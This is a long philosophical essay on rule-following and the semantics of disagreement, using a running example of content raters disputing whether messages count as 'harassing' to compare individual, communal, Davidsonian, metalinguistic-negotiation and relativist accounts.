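Ana said no to message 3, the long thread, at midnight, and she says yes the next morning. She assumes that something went wrong on one of the two occasions and looks for a cause, whereas the tigroo-spotters would let both verdicts stand. She notices that she also miscounts and misses typing errors at midnight. She also notices that when she rereads other threads in the morning, she often reverses verdicts she gave at night but rarely ones she gave in the morning. So she blames her tiredness and discounts the no. Tiredness is now an unfavourable condition for her use of "harassing", although nobody gave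 her a list of such conditions in advance.

Ana doesn't need to be this careful with every message. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, compares habit to a herd of cattle that a cowboy follows from behind. He does nothing while the animals keep to the route, but he is in control because he would notice a stray and bring it back. Similarly, Ana can rate by habit as long as she would stop and think when a verdict looked odd.

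This gives Pettit a reply to Guardo's privilege argument. He can say that Ana's own practice rejects what she says when tired, and that without some such practice there would be nothing she was trying to get right. His account can also detect errors that all the raters share. If every rater missed the abuse at midnight, comparing the raters with one another would not reveal the error, but comparing their midnight verdicts with their morning ones would.

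The discrepancy in message 2 is between people. When speakers disagree about whether something has a property, Pettit writes, they can recognise that at least one of them "is not operating properly". The nine-to-one vote gives the raters a reason to look for interference but does not show where it is. If they find that Ana had confused the sender with somebody who once bullied her, she should discount her yes. If they find that the other nine had read two hundred jokes in a row and had stopped reading to the end, those nine should discount their verdicts, and Ana may have been right although everyone else disagreed with her, which the simple communal theory rules out.

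### Is Pettit's account circular?

Suppose the raters discover that Ana received jokes like the one in message 2 for several months. This may have made her oversensitive, but it may also have taught her to recognise a kind of harassment that her colleagues overlook. Whether her experience improves or interferes with her judgement seems to depend on whether such jokes are harassing, but the search for interference was supposed to help settle that question.

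Pettit can reply that the raters don't need to know the answer beforehand, because they can try discounting different sets of responses and see which choice leaves the fewest discrepancies. But agreement alone doesn't determine which responses to discount. Ana could make her verdicts on the thread consistent by discounting the morning yes instead of the midnight no. She has good reason to discount the midnight no, because she also makes mistakes about numbers and spelling at midnight. But this reason assumes that she can already recognise errors in counting and spelling. It explains how she corrects one rule with the help of others, but not how she came to follow any rules at all.

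The notion of a discrepancy raises a similar problem. Ana's "yes" conflicts with her colleagues' "no" only if they mean the same thing by "harassing". Somebody also has to decide whose answers she should compare with her own, which raises the membership problem again.

Pettit notes Miller's suggestion that the account may presuppose the rule-following it is meant to explain. Pettit responds with a story about imaginary creatures who resemble us but do not yet follow rules. They start with dispositions like the pigeon's. They also hunt and gather together, which requires them to think about kinds of things, since one creature cannot help another look for a plant without some idea of which kind to look for. Finally, they teach one another. A teacher and a learner cannot shrug off their disagreements as the tigroo-spotters do, so they come to treat a disagreement as a sign that one of them is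 wrong. Pettit claims that these practices would very probably lead such creatures to follow rules, and that we can understand our own rule-following on this model.

The story makes it easier to see how creatures could come to follow rules without first having definitions of them. It is less convincing as an answer to Kripke's sceptic, because even the pigeon in it has beliefs about boxes, and the hunters have beliefs about which animals are of the same kind. The sceptic will ask what makes these beliefs about one kind and not some quus-like alternative. Pettit treats this as a separate question. He wants to explain how a rule can guide somebody who is trying to follow it, a problem that does not arise for a simple animal or a robot, even though we may wonder what their states represent.

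The raters might also find no interference. All ten are rested, they know who sent the joke and to whom, and nothing in their pasts seems relevant. They could insist that some hidden influence has misled one side, but after a thorough search they would have little reason to believe it. They could conclude that Ana was following a different rule from the others all along, which would give the same outcome for message 2 as the individual theory. Or they could conclude that they share a rule that does not settle this joke. The outline of Pettit's account fits the last two conclusions equally well, because the practice has ruled out neither a yes nor a no.

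It also matters whether we count only disagreements that actually occur, as message 4 shows. Nobody in the pool has ever disagreed about the dialect insult, so no rater has any reason yet to discount the unanimous no. We could also count the disagreement that would arise if someone explained the insult to one of them. But countless other disagreements would arise in other circumstances, and choosing which of them to count is much like choosing the favourable conditions ourselves, when the practice of mutual correction was supposed to identify them for us.

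### Two speakers without a shared usage

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that nobody could mean anything without having communicated with someone else. Unlike the communal theorists, he denied that speakers have to use words in the same way.

In *The Second Person* (1992), Davidson considers what a speaker's words respond to. When a child says "table" in front of a table, the table is one cause of her response, but so are the light that reaches her eyes and the activity of her nerves. Davidson thinks that if she had always been alone, nothing would make her word about the table rather than one of the other causes. Suppose a second person also responds to the table, and each notices how the other responds. The two chains of causes meet at the table, so it is the natural thing for both to be talking about. Davidson calls this triangulation.

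Two people can triangulate without making the same sound. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), Davidson discusses Sheridan's character Mrs Malaprop, who says "epitaphs" when she means "epithets". Her audience understands her anyway. Listeners arrive with expectations about how she will use her words, which Davidson calls a prior theory, and adjust them as she speaks, forming what he calls a passing theory. Communication succeeds if speaker and listener share a passing theory for that utterance, even if nobody else has ever used the word that way.

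Suppose Ben, one of the other nine raters, has worked beside Ana for years and knows that she calls jokes at someone's expense "harassing", so he understands her when she says yes to the joke. On the communal theory, she has still applied the word wrongly. On Davidson's view, she may have said something true in her own idiolect, and Ben's no may be true in his. Unlike the individual theory, however, Davidson's view implies that if Ana had been alone since birth, with the same dispositions to make noises, she would have meant nothing by them.

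In *Meaning and Practice*, Verheggen argues from Wittgenstein's texts for a connection between meaning and other people. Nothing can serve as a standard for a word independently of how people use it, because any object or mental picture resembles other things in many respects. Speakers therefore have to determine which respects matter. Verheggen argues that, to do this, a speaker must recognise something as a standard, and so as something she could fail to meet even when she thinks she has met it. It is not enough that her uses happen to follow a pattern. A person who has always been alone never has to settle what counts as the same kind of thing, since whatever she counts as the same will be the same for her. Other people can confront her with a different view of things, and she has to settle on an answer to communicate with them.

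Verheggen points out that none of this requires the speaker to share her community's standards. Training teaches a child that some uses are correct and others are not. She needs to grasp this to mean anything, but she does not have to draw the line where her teachers do.

The weakest step is the claim about the person who has always been alone. Azzouni's Crusoe could tell from his missing coconuts that something had gone wrong. Verheggen could answer that the missing coconuts don't force Crusoe to decide what "the same" means in his counting. That seems fair, but it isn't obvious that a conversation forces a speaker to decide this either. Blackburn's "Goodmanned" community shows that two people can get along for years without discovering that they would classify some new case differently.

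According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson holds that the meanings of words and the contents of thoughts depend on each other for their explanation. This will disappoint a theorist who wants to reduce meaning to something simpler, but it means Davidson doesn't have to specify favourable conditions without mentioning what people believe. An interpreter works out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, assuming that the speaker is mostly right about the things they can both observe.

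Ben therefore has a choice that the raters in Pettit's account do not have while they are looking for interference. He can suppose that Ana means what he means by "harassing" and is wrong about the joke, or that she means something slightly broader and is right about it. His assumption that she is mostly right does not decide between these, because one mistake in four thousand messages would still leave her right nearly all the time. He might ask her how she would judge other jokes, and her answers might make one interpretation much simpler than the other. If they don't, Davidson would say both may be acceptable, as long as Ben adjusts what he takes Ana to believe to fit what he takes her to mean. Davidson would compare this to giving the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

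## How each view says a disagreement can be resolved

Ana says the mocking joke in message 2 is harassing, and Ben says it isn't. Both are rested, both know who sent it and to whom, and neither changes their mind on a second reading. If they disagree about the joke, it makes sense to keep looking for something one of them has missed, but if they only use the word "harassing" differently, studying the joke won't settle anything. Critics of the individual theory think it implies that Ana and Ben don't disagree at all.

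### The lost-disagreement argument

Applied to message 2, the critics' argument is:

1. Ana is steadily disposed to call the joke harassing, and Ben is steadily disposed not to.
2. On the individual theory, each speaker's dispositions fix the extension of that speaker's word, so the joke falls under Ana's word but not under Ben's.
3. Therefore, Ana's "The joke is harassing" and Ben's "The joke is not harassing" are both true.
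4. Two statements that are both true do not contradict each other.
5. If their statements do not contradict each other, Ana and Ben do not disagree.
6. But they obviously do disagree, so the individual theory is false.

Philosophers have used this form of argument against many theories. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) quotes a version by the linguist Peter Lasersohn. If "Roller coasters are fun" meant that they are fun for the speaker, someone who replied "No, they're not" would not be contradicting the first speaker.

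*Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law* (Marques, 2019) discusses an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York court had to decide whether a man could inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills had no rule about murderers. Judge Gray read it literally, while Judge Earl argued that the legislators could not have intended murderers to profit from their crimes. The judges wanted incompatible rulings on the estate, but Dworkin argued that if each used "law" for whatever met his own criteria, they were only "talking past one another", as if one meant savings banks and the other riverbanks.

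A defender of the individual theory can question several of the steps. The second step holds on Warren's version, but not if only obvious cases, such as the threat in message 1, fix what a word means. Ana and Ben might then share an extension, and one of them would be wrong about the joke. Plunkett and Sundell call a speaker's pattern of use one crucial kind of evidence about what she means, but allow that other factors might outweigh it. A rater's judgement of one joke among four thousand messages is only a small part of that pattern.

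A difference in meaning does not always prevent contradiction, either. Plunkett and Sundell imagine one person saying that John is not tall, meaning tall for a philosopher, and another saying that he is tall, meaning tall for a basketball player. They cannot both be right. Similarly, suppose Ana's sense of "harassing" covers everything that Ben's does, plus mocking jokes. If Ben called a message harassing and Ana said it wasn't, they would contradict each other. They can both be right about the joke only because Ana calls it harassing and Ben says it isn't.

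One could also accept that Ana and Ben do not disagree. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer conceded that one "really never does dispute about questions of value". But this is hard to believe when two people are arguing about whether to delete a joke, so most defenders try to show that Ana and Ben do disagree.

### Would they agree on reflection?

Perhaps what matters is what Ana and Ben would say after learning all the facts and thinking them over, not what they are disposed to say now. If both would end up calling the joke harassing, then the word "harassing", as each of them uses it, already applies to the joke, and Ben is mistaken by his own standard. In that case they really disagree, and the way to resolve it is to keep thinking and talking.

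*Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory of 1952 can account for genuine moral disagreement because it is both dispositional and absolute. The theory is dispositional because it takes an ethical statement to be about how an ideal observer would react, and absolute because the standard is the same for all speakers. If Ana and Ben were both talking about this observer's reaction to the joke, they could not both be right.

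An individual theorist can't assume that everyone has the same standard, because Ana and Ben might still disagree after more reflection. If they would, the lost-disagreement argument applies to them again. Since they can't tell beforehand whether they would, they may not know whether they are disagreeing now. We would also have to exclude agreement reached for the wrong reasons, such as Ben getting tired of arguing. As we saw with full information, it is hard to say which changes of mind should count without assuming what the speaker originally meant.

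### Disagreement without contradiction

Plunkett and Sundell argue that people can disagree without contradicting each other. Suppose one person says that there is one proton in a helium nucleus, and another replies that there are two. On a familiar though disputed analysis of number words, "there is one" literally means that there is at least one. Both statements are then true, since a helium nucleus has exactly two protons. But the speakers still disagree, because the first believes and conveys that there is exactly one.

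People can also disagree without talking to each other, as David Lewis does with Hegel about how to do philosophy. Plunkett and Sundell therefore look for disagreement in what people accept rather than in the sentences they say. They propose that two people disagree only if one accepts something whose demands on her are rationally incompatible with the demands of something the other accepts. What they accept may be a belief, a plan or a desire.

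So Ana and Ben may disagree in attitude. If she wants the joke taken down and he wants it left up, they can't both get what they want, whatever either of them means by "harassing". But not every difference in attitude is a disagreement. If Ana likes coffee and Ben likes tea, each can have the drink they prefer. This reply works best when two people have to decide together or care what the other does.

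Raters may also disagree about how to use a word. Plunkett and Sundell describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but their kitchen has no settled threshold for how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. By calling the chili spicy or not spicy, each is pushing for a particular threshold. The threshold matters because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy tend to stop adding spice. This is a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how a word should be used that people carry out by using the word.

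Words without an adjustable threshold can cause such disputes too. In an example from Peter Ludlow, people on a sports radio programme argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. They knew how fast he was and which races he had won, but they disagreed about whether to call a horse an athlete. Another example is whether waterboarding is torture. Under the United Nations definition, severe suffering is enough, while a former US Justice Department definition requires pain of the level that accompanies death or organ failure. Two speakers who follow different definitions may both speak truly in their own terms, but they can still disagree about which definition is better for a debate about the treatment of prisoners.

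On this analysis, Ana thinks the pool should use "harassing" to cover the joke, and Ben disagrees. To resolve this, they should ask what the pool needs the word for. If the employer deletes every message that the raters call harassing, Ben may have good reasons to want a narrow use. If the label only prompts someone to check on the recipient, a broader use may be better.

Ana may protest that she is talking about the joke, not about English. Plunkett and Sundell reply that ordinary speakers can be mistaken about how their language works and should not be expected to have intuitions about such a fine distinction. They also separate what a dispute is about from why people have it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they need to decide which car to buy. Similarly, Ana may be arguing about a word because she cares about what happens to people who receive such jokes.

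Rast (2017), in *Value Disagreement and Two Aspects of Meaning*, accepts that metalinguistic negotiations occur but doubts that they explain most important disputes about value. If the two speakers in his examples were arguing about which definition of "torture" best fits established use, they could ask other speakers, and there would be nothing to negotiate. But if they are trying to agree on a new use, they might agree that waterboarding is not torture and still be wrong.

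Plunkett and Sundell could answer that some definitions are better than others, so Anna and Bob might have chosen a bad one. Rast wants to allow for more. He thinks speakers share a loose core meaning, which they need for everyday communication, but may disagree about a more exact meaning that is supposed to capture what the thing really is. Ana and Ben would then roughly agree about what counts as harassment but disagree about what it really is. This fits the way people argue about torture, but it leaves open whether anything in the world could show that Ana's account of harassment is better than Ben's.

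### Barring the disputed word

Ana and Ben could find out how much of their dispute is about the word by trying to continue it without the word. Chalmers develops this test in *Verbal Disputes*, starting from William James's example of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if this means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, behind it and on its other side. Once people distinguish the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

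According to Chalmers, a dispute is verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His test has three steps:

1. Bar the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word over which the parties still disagree, where that disagreement is not itself verbal and is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it probably was.

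Chalmers says roughly that one disagreement is part of another if settling the first either way would settle the second the same way. His test of barring a word can fail if the language has too few other words to express the disagreement that remains. If "good" were a language's only moral word, barring it would leave speakers unable to state their moral disputes, but this would not show that the disputes were verbal. This problem is unlikely to arise with "harassing", because English has many other words for mistreatment.

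Suppose Ana and Ben must discuss a joke without using "harassing" or its obvious synonyms. Ana might say, "An ordinary person would feel humiliated by this joke," and Ben might reply that most people would laugh. If agreeing with Ana about this would lead Ben to call the joke harassing, and agreeing with Ben would lead Ana to stop calling it harassing, they have found a substantive part of their dispute. They can show the joke to some ordinary people and see how they react.

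But Ana and Ben may agree that the sender meant no harm and that an ordinary recipient would be hurt. Chalmers recommends introducing a new word for each sense. Say that a message is *harassing-1* if its sender wants to hurt the recipient, and *harassing-2* if it would hurt an ordinary recipient. Ana and Ben then agree that the joke is harassing-2 but not harassing-1. If they disagree about nothing else, they are only arguing about which of these "harassing" means. Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the usual response to such a diagnosis is to declare the dispute over.

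It may be too early for that. Ana and Ben might still disagree about whether to delete the joke even if they can't use the word "harassing". Chalmers would ask how this disagreement relates to the original one. If Ben would say, "Delete it, but it isn't harassing," the two are separate. If he would change his verdict on harassment only because he saw a reason to use the word more broadly, the original dispute still counts as verbal, because deletion bears on it only through the question of how to use the word. But some verbal disputes matter. Chalmers thinks that what we call torture, marriage or murder can make a serious difference to people's lives, and what a pool of raters calls harassment can too, on a smaller scale.

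Chalmers also shows that two people can contradict each other without disagreeing substantively. Suppose both parties to the squirrel dispute defer to their community about what "go round" means, and the community gives it only one meaning. One of them then asserts exactly what the other denies, so one of them is wrong. But they still agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, and the dispute is as pointless as before. This matters for the communal theory because a shared meaning isn't enough to give people something worth arguing about.

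### What a poll can settle

On the communal theory, Ana and Ben use "harassing" with the same extension, so they contradict each other about the joke, and the lost-disagreement argument does not apply to them. If they agree about everything else, the only question left is how their community is disposed to use the word. They can settle that with a poll, which comes out nine to one against Ana.

Plunkett and Sundell extend the linguist Chris Barker's example of a question that a poll could settle. At a party, a foreign guest asks what counts as tall in this country. The host points to the physicist Richard Feynman and says, "Feynman is tall." The guest can already see how tall Feynman is, so he learns the local standard from the remark. If another guest objects that Feynman is not tall, they probably disagree about the local standard, which they could find out by asking around.

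But a poll need not answer Ana's question. She might say, "I know all nine of you disagree with me, but I still think this joke is harassing." On the simple communal theory, this would be like admitting that the word does not cover the joke and then insisting that it does. Yet we understand her easily, and she doesn't seem confused about English.

Suppose Ana goes further and campaigns against such jokes. On Monday she says that they are all harassing, and that the pool has missed this because nobody ever asked the recipients. On the simple communal theory, her claim is false on Monday. By Friday she has persuaded five colleagues, so six of the ten raters, including Ana, now hold her view. Under majority rule, "harassing" now covers the jokes. Her new allies can truly say that Monday's joke was harassing in Friday's sense of the word, but not that Ana was right on Monday, because her claim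 was false given what the word meant then.

This is the problem of the moral reformer, who claims that her community is wrong, not just that it should change how it speaks. Rast makes a similar point about torture. Even if everyone in a community had always agreed that no torture took place there, it is hard to see how their agreement alone could settle whether waterboarding is torture. The individual theory does not help the reformer much either. On that theory, she may have spoken truly on Monday, but so did her opponents if their words have different extensions.

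A communal theorist could reply that a judgement is right if the community would agree with it under favourable conditions. Ana was then right on Monday if her colleagues were already disposed to agree with her once they had heard from the recipients. This reply helps reformers who bring new information, but not those whom an informed community would still reject. The theorist could also say that meaning depends on the community's general beliefs as well as its verdicts. If the pool already accepted that a message is harassing when it demeans the recipient, Ana could show that its verdicts on jokes conflicted with that principle. Many reformers argue this way, but some also reject the community's principle.

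Finally, the theorist could treat Ana's claim as a proposal to change the language. But she could have made that proposal by saying, "Let's start calling these jokes harassing," without claiming that they already were. The sceptical solution puts her in a better position, because her colleagues' agreement would entitle them to call her wrong without making her wrong.

### Two communities with one word

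A poll is even less useful when whole communities differ. In *The Language of Morals*, the English philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary on an island whose people use "good" as a general word of praise, as he does, but apply it to those who collect many scalps. (Plunkett and Sundell use the case but reject its stereotype of native peoples.) If the things people apply a word to determine its meaning, the missionary and the islanders mean different things by "good". But Hare thought they clearly disagreed, so he concluded that they mean the same thing, and that "good" is a word for commending people and actions rather than describing them.

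Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's Twin Earth to make the same kind of point. On Earth, one natural property causally regulates people's use of words like "good" and "right". On Moral Twin Earth, which is otherwise the same, a different property does. If the inhabitants of the two planets met and argued about what is right, they would seem to disagree about morals and not just use "right" with different meanings. Horgan and Timmons use this case against theories on which causes fix the meaning of moral terms, but the communal theory has the same difficulty. It gives members of one community a shared subject to disagree about, but it gives none to members of two communities with different dispositions.

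Plunkett and Sundell reply with a version of the case in which "morally right" means something like *maximising overall utility* on Earth and *in accord with the Categorical Imperative*, Kant's supreme principle of morality, on Moral Twin Earth. Bob, an Earthling, says that lying to promote happiness is often morally right. Chris, from Moral Twin Earth, says it never is. Each may be saying something true, but Bob thinks people should use the utilitarian concept to decide how to live and what to hold each other responsible for, and Chris thinks they should use the Kantian one. They disagreed about this before they met, so their disagreement does not depend on sharing a word.

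If Bob and Chris also mean different things by "should", their disagreement about which concept people should use seems to disappear too. Plunkett and Sundell admit that basic words such as "ought" and "good" may be the hardest cases for their analysis. But because their notion of disagreement covers plans as well as beliefs, they can say that Bob and Chris have incompatible plans for how people are to live. This brings them close to Hare, although unlike him they don't make the conflict part of what the words mean.

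### The five-to-five split

Suppose Ana says yes to message 5 and Ben is one of the five raters who say no. If the community is the pool of raters, the communal theory does not settle whether "harassing" covers the message, and a second poll would not help unless someone had changed their mind.

Yet they may argue about message 5 as seriously as about the joke. Communal theorists could explain this as a metalinguistic negotiation, since the raters are in much the same position as Oscar and Callie with the chili. So communal theorists need this explanation too, and can hardly object when individual theorists use it for the joke. On the communal theory, though, if the pool agrees on a new use, it gives the word a more definite extension for everyone, whereas on the individual theory each rater has to come to use the word in the new way.

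### Lewis and the question of who "we" are

In his 1989 dispositional theory of value, David Lewis tried to avoid choosing one group in advance. As Marques sets it out, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions. To value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance with it. The theory explains what values are rather than how words get their extensions, but it also has to specify whose dispositions count.

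In a passage that Marques quotes, Lewis first takes "we" to mean all mankind. If people's dispositions turn out to differ, "we" might mean everyone nowadays, everyone except some peculiar people on distant islands, only the two people talking, or in the end only the speaker. Lewis describes the position he means to commit himself to as "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise".

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether it would be good to have fewer such jokes. On Lewis's theory, they should try to imagine this as fully as they can. Ben could imagine opening a joke like this every morning, and Ana could imagine colleagues who no longer dare to tease one another. If everyone would respond alike after imagining this fully, the question has one answer for everybody, and at least one of Ana and Ben is wrong. If only some people would respond as Ana does, she can restrict her claim to a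 smaller "we", but if that group leaves out Ben, she no longer contradicts him.

Andy Egan objects that neither way of understanding "we" is satisfactory. If "we" includes everyone, there may be no values, because there may be nothing that everyone would desire to desire. If it includes only people who respond alike, then humans and Martians, or we and some other group, have different kinds of value. People from different groups who differ about value would then not be talking about the same thing, yet Egan thinks they should still count as disagreeing.

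Marques accepts that people with different standards may be talking about different properties. She replies that when people talk about values, they usually also express attitudes that guide action, and these attitudes can conflict even if the properties differ. Rast reports Dan López de Sa's related proposal that people who discuss what is good often presuppose that they have similar standards, so that what is good for one is usually good for the other. If Ana and Ben both assume this, their argument about the joke makes sense even if the assumption is false.

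### Can both of them be right?

Relativists try to preserve the contradiction between Ana and Ben without saying that either has made a mistake. Rast explains their proposal with the sentence "Roller coasters are fun". For a relativist, the sentence has the same content whoever utters it, but that content is true or false only relative to an assessor. If Bob asserts it and Anna denies it, their disagreement is faultless, because the content is true as assessed by Bob and false as assessed by Anna, and neither assessment has priority. A contextualist might instead say that the speaker's taste is part of the content, so that when Bob utters the sentence, it means that roller coasters are fun for Bob.

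If "harassing" works like this, Ana and Ben do contradict each other, since he denies exactly what she asserts. Each can also say that the other is wrong, because each one's statement is false by the other's standard. Anyone else who assesses the joke may agree with either.

This proposal avoids the conclusion of the lost-disagreement argument, but it does not settle what Ana and Ben should do about the joke. If both are right by their own standards, it is not clear why either should give way, yet the joke must be either deleted or left up. The proposal also doesn't fit every disagreement. Someone who mistakes a dialect insult for a greeting has misunderstood it, and her judgement is presumably wrong even by her own standard.

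Rast thinks relativism may be right for "fun" and "tasty" but finds it implausible for "torture" and "right". "Harassing" seems to fall in between, since whether a joke is tiresome may well depend on who is assessing it, but whether it frightened the recipient does not. Relativists also still have to say whose standard matters. Rast notes that they could choose an ideal observer's instead of Ana's or Ben's, but then Ana and Ben would no longer both be right.

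### What to do about the four messages

On nearly every view, the remedy is to ask Ana about the long thread again when she is rested and to explain the dialect insult to everyone. The main exception is the simple communal theory, on which the unanimous verdict on the insult is already correct. Which view the raters accept matters most for the joke and the split message, because they may have nothing left to learn about the messages themselves. The table uses Warren's version of the individual theory, with full information added for message 4. Under "mutual correction" it follows Pettit's practice of looking for what interfered with a judgement. The sceptical solution offers no procedure of its own, so its row describes what people ordinarily do.

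| Position | 2. Joke | 3. Long thread | 4. Dialect insult | 5. Split message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual theory | Recheck conditions, then record two meanings | Recheck conditions | Inform | Recheck conditions, then record two meanings |
| Simple communal theory | Poll: not harassing | Poll: harassing | Poll: not harassing | A poll settles nothing, so negotiate the word |
| Communal theory with favourable conditions | Recheck conditions, then poll | Recheck conditions, then poll | Inform, then poll | Recheck conditions and poll; if still split, negotiate the word |
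| Sceptical solution | Keep arguing; colleagues may call Ana wrong | Recheck conditions | Inform | Keep arguing |
| Deference | Defer to whoever both accept as an authority | Recheck conditions | Defer to someone who knows the dialect | Defer to an outside authority, if there is one |
| Mutual correction | Recheck conditions on both sides; if nothing interfered, record two meanings or leave the case open | Recheck conditions and discount the tired verdict | Inform, then discount the uninformed verdicts | Recheck conditions for all ten; if nothing interfered, record two meanings or leave the case open |
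| Metalinguistic negotiation | Negotiate the word | Recheck conditions | Inform | Negotiate the word |
| Relativism | Record one meaning and two standards | Recheck conditions | Inform | Record one meaning and two standards |

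## What the choice implies for theories of language

If Ana and Ben mean different things by "harassing", do they still speak the same language? Both would say they speak English, but philosophers and linguists disagree about whether English is anything more than the ways individual people speak.

### Idiolects and common languages

The American linguist Noam Chomsky gives priority to the individual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* (2004), he thinks that part of the human brain, the language faculty, starts in a state common to everyone. As a child hears people talk, the faculty develops into a fairly stable adult state. The person's I-language is what the faculty represents at a given stage. Other people influenced how Ana's language faculty developed, but a linguist can describe the result without mentioning them. Chomsky's view differs from the individual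 theory because he treats a speaker's behaviour only as evidence about her language faculty.

Chomsky doubts that languages such as English have any place in science. One reason for doubt is that their boundaries are often political. Serbo-Croatian stopped being one language almost overnight, although people went on speaking much as before. Some dialects that we call Dutch are closer to the dialects we call German across the border than to those on the Dutch coast.

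Dummett takes the opposite view. He describes an idiolect as "a partial, and partly incorrect, theory" of what words mean in the common language (quoted in Lassiter, 2008, *Semantic Externalism, Language Variation, and Sociolinguistic Accommodation*). Ana's idiolect could then have gaps and mistakes, like a newcomer's idea of a town's streets.

In *Idiolects*, Heck reconstructs Dummett's reasons for denying that we can explain the meanings of a speaker's words without a common language. Dummett wants to explain how people communicate, and he thinks this requires them to agree on what sentences mean, even if they work out the meanings differently. He also thinks we cannot describe how someone uses her words without mentioning her willingness to follow what others accept as correct. He could still let linguists study idiolects for their own purposes.

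### Lewis on convention

David Lewis tried to explain a shared language in terms of the beliefs, preferences and actions of individuals. He starts with abstract languages, which are functions that pair sentences with meanings. Nobody uses most of these. A population uses a language L if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L. People are truthful in L if they utter a sentence only when they believe it is true in L, and trusting in L if they believe that the sentences other people utter are true in L.

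The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six conditions for such a convention, which have to hold only to a significant degree:

1. Everyone is truthful and trusting in L.
2. Everyone believes that the others are.
3. This belief gives each of them a reason to be truthful and trusting in L too.
4. They generally prefer that everyone conforms rather than slightly fewer people.
5. Another language would have served the same purpose.
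6. They all know that the first five conditions hold, know that the others know it, and so on.

Driving on the right is a convention in the same sense. Each driver has a reason to keep right because the others do, although keeping left would have worked just as well. Similarly, Ana has a reason to use "harassing" as her colleagues do, even if no authority tells her to and nobody counts votes.

Lewis's account takes people's beliefs for granted, so it does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who can ask whether the raters are truthful in a language where "harassing" means harassing or one where it means quarassing. Barber and Garcia Ramirez (2021), in *Notes to Idiolects*, report that Chomsky made a related complaint, criticising Lewis for assuming fixed populations and describing L as a set of utterances "selected on some obscure basis".

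Mrs Malaprop is also a problem for Lewis, because her audience understands "epitaphs" without any prior convention of using it for epithets. A defender of Lewis can reply that she and her audience are still truthful and trusting, but in a language they settle on as she speaks. The defender must then accept that general intelligence, and not only convention, explains how they understand each other.

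### Dialects without borders

Lassiter rejects both Dummett's common language and the isolated idiolect. Against the common language, he points to the Indo-Aryan languages, spoken from Assam to Afghanistan. People in each village can understand those in the next, but the region contains hundreds of mutually unintelligible forms of speech, with no natural place to draw a line between languages. If speaking the same language means being able to understand each other, speaker A can share a language with B, and B with C, although A and C do not share one.

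Lassiter argues that theories of truth and reference need a precise notion of a language, even though biologists manage with a vague notion of a species. A communal theorist could still say that a vague boundary matters only for words that people near it use differently. But then the relevant community may vary from word to word, so two people may belong to the same community for "arthritis" but not for "harassing".

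Lassiter objects to isolated idiolects because people often accept that they have used a word wrongly. He explains this with an idea from sociolinguistics, that people adjust their speech to suit their audience, for instance moving closer to a listener's style to show solidarity and further from it to show distance. They do this by guessing how listeners will hear them, and they can guess wrong.

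Lassiter extends the idea to meaning. A speaker identifies with certain people and is disposed to accept correction from them if she has the appropriate information. These dispositions select the community whose use sets the standard for her words, but she may be mistaken about how that community uses a word. Ana may defer to the pool at work and to her family at home. If her family calls mocking jokes harassing, her judgement that the joke is harassing can be wrong at work and right at home.

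This avoids having to assign Ana permanently to one community. The drawback is that someone who defers to nobody can mean whatever he likes. Lassiter accepts this even for Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, who uses "glory" to mean "a nice knock-down argument". Lassiter thinks Humpty may do so if he is willing to isolate himself socially.

### How Ben understands Ana

On Dummett's view, Ben understands Ana because both know what her sentence means in their common language. Heck argues that the common language adds nothing to this explanation. In one example, Heck tells a student, "Prof. Parsons is teaching." What the student comes to believe depends on how she understands the sentence. If she thought it meant that Benny Parsons was racing, she would come to believe he was racing, whatever the sentence means in English.

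But it isn't enough for speaker and listener to understand a sentence in the same way. If both happened to take "Prof. Parsons is teaching" to mean that Benny Parsons was racing, the student listening would form the belief the speaker intended, but only by luck. She would not know it was true, even if the speaker did.

Dummett could say that the two of them lack knowledge because they are wrong about English. Heck answers with the example of "livid", which traditionally means bluish-grey, although many people think it means flushed. Suppose he and his friend Steve both think so, and not by coincidence. When he says, "Jones was livid," Steve learns that Jones was red in the face. Communication seems to have succeeded, even though both are mistaken by the dictionary definition. Heck concludes that the speakers have to agree knowingly on what the sentence means, although he admits he cannot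 say exactly what this involves.

The philosopher David Wiggins suspects that we need a common language to distinguish getting a message across from saying it. Suppose Bob and Patrick agree to say the opposite of what they mean for a day. Bob says, "Gary is not home," and Patrick learns that Gary is home. Although both know how to take the sentence, Bob does not seem to have said that Gary is home. Heck places the difference in the speakers' minds. Without having to decide, they normally hear the sentence as meaning that Gary is not home, and a one-day agreement does not change that.

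The other accounts require less than Dummett's. For Chomsky, Ben starts by assuming that Ana uses her words as he does, and adjusts if this causes trouble. On Lewis's account, their convention gives Ben a reason to take her at her word. Lassiter thinks shared meaning is only an interpreter's reasonable first guess, so he does not expect any theory to guarantee that people understand each other.

### Correctness and obligation

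"Harassing" applies correctly to the threat in message 1. That Ana ought to call the threat harassing is an additional claim. On a common reading, Kripke's normativity objection to dispositional theories depends on this additional claim. "The relation of meaning and intention to future action", he writes, "is normative, not descriptive." A dispositional theorist can predict that someone who means addition will answer 125 to 68 + 57. Kripke thinks the theorist needs to explain why that person *should* answer 125 if she wants to be faithful to what she meant.

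Unlike the objection from error, this objection would still apply even if dispositions gave every word the right extension, because a list of what Ana would say in favourable conditions does not specify what she should say.

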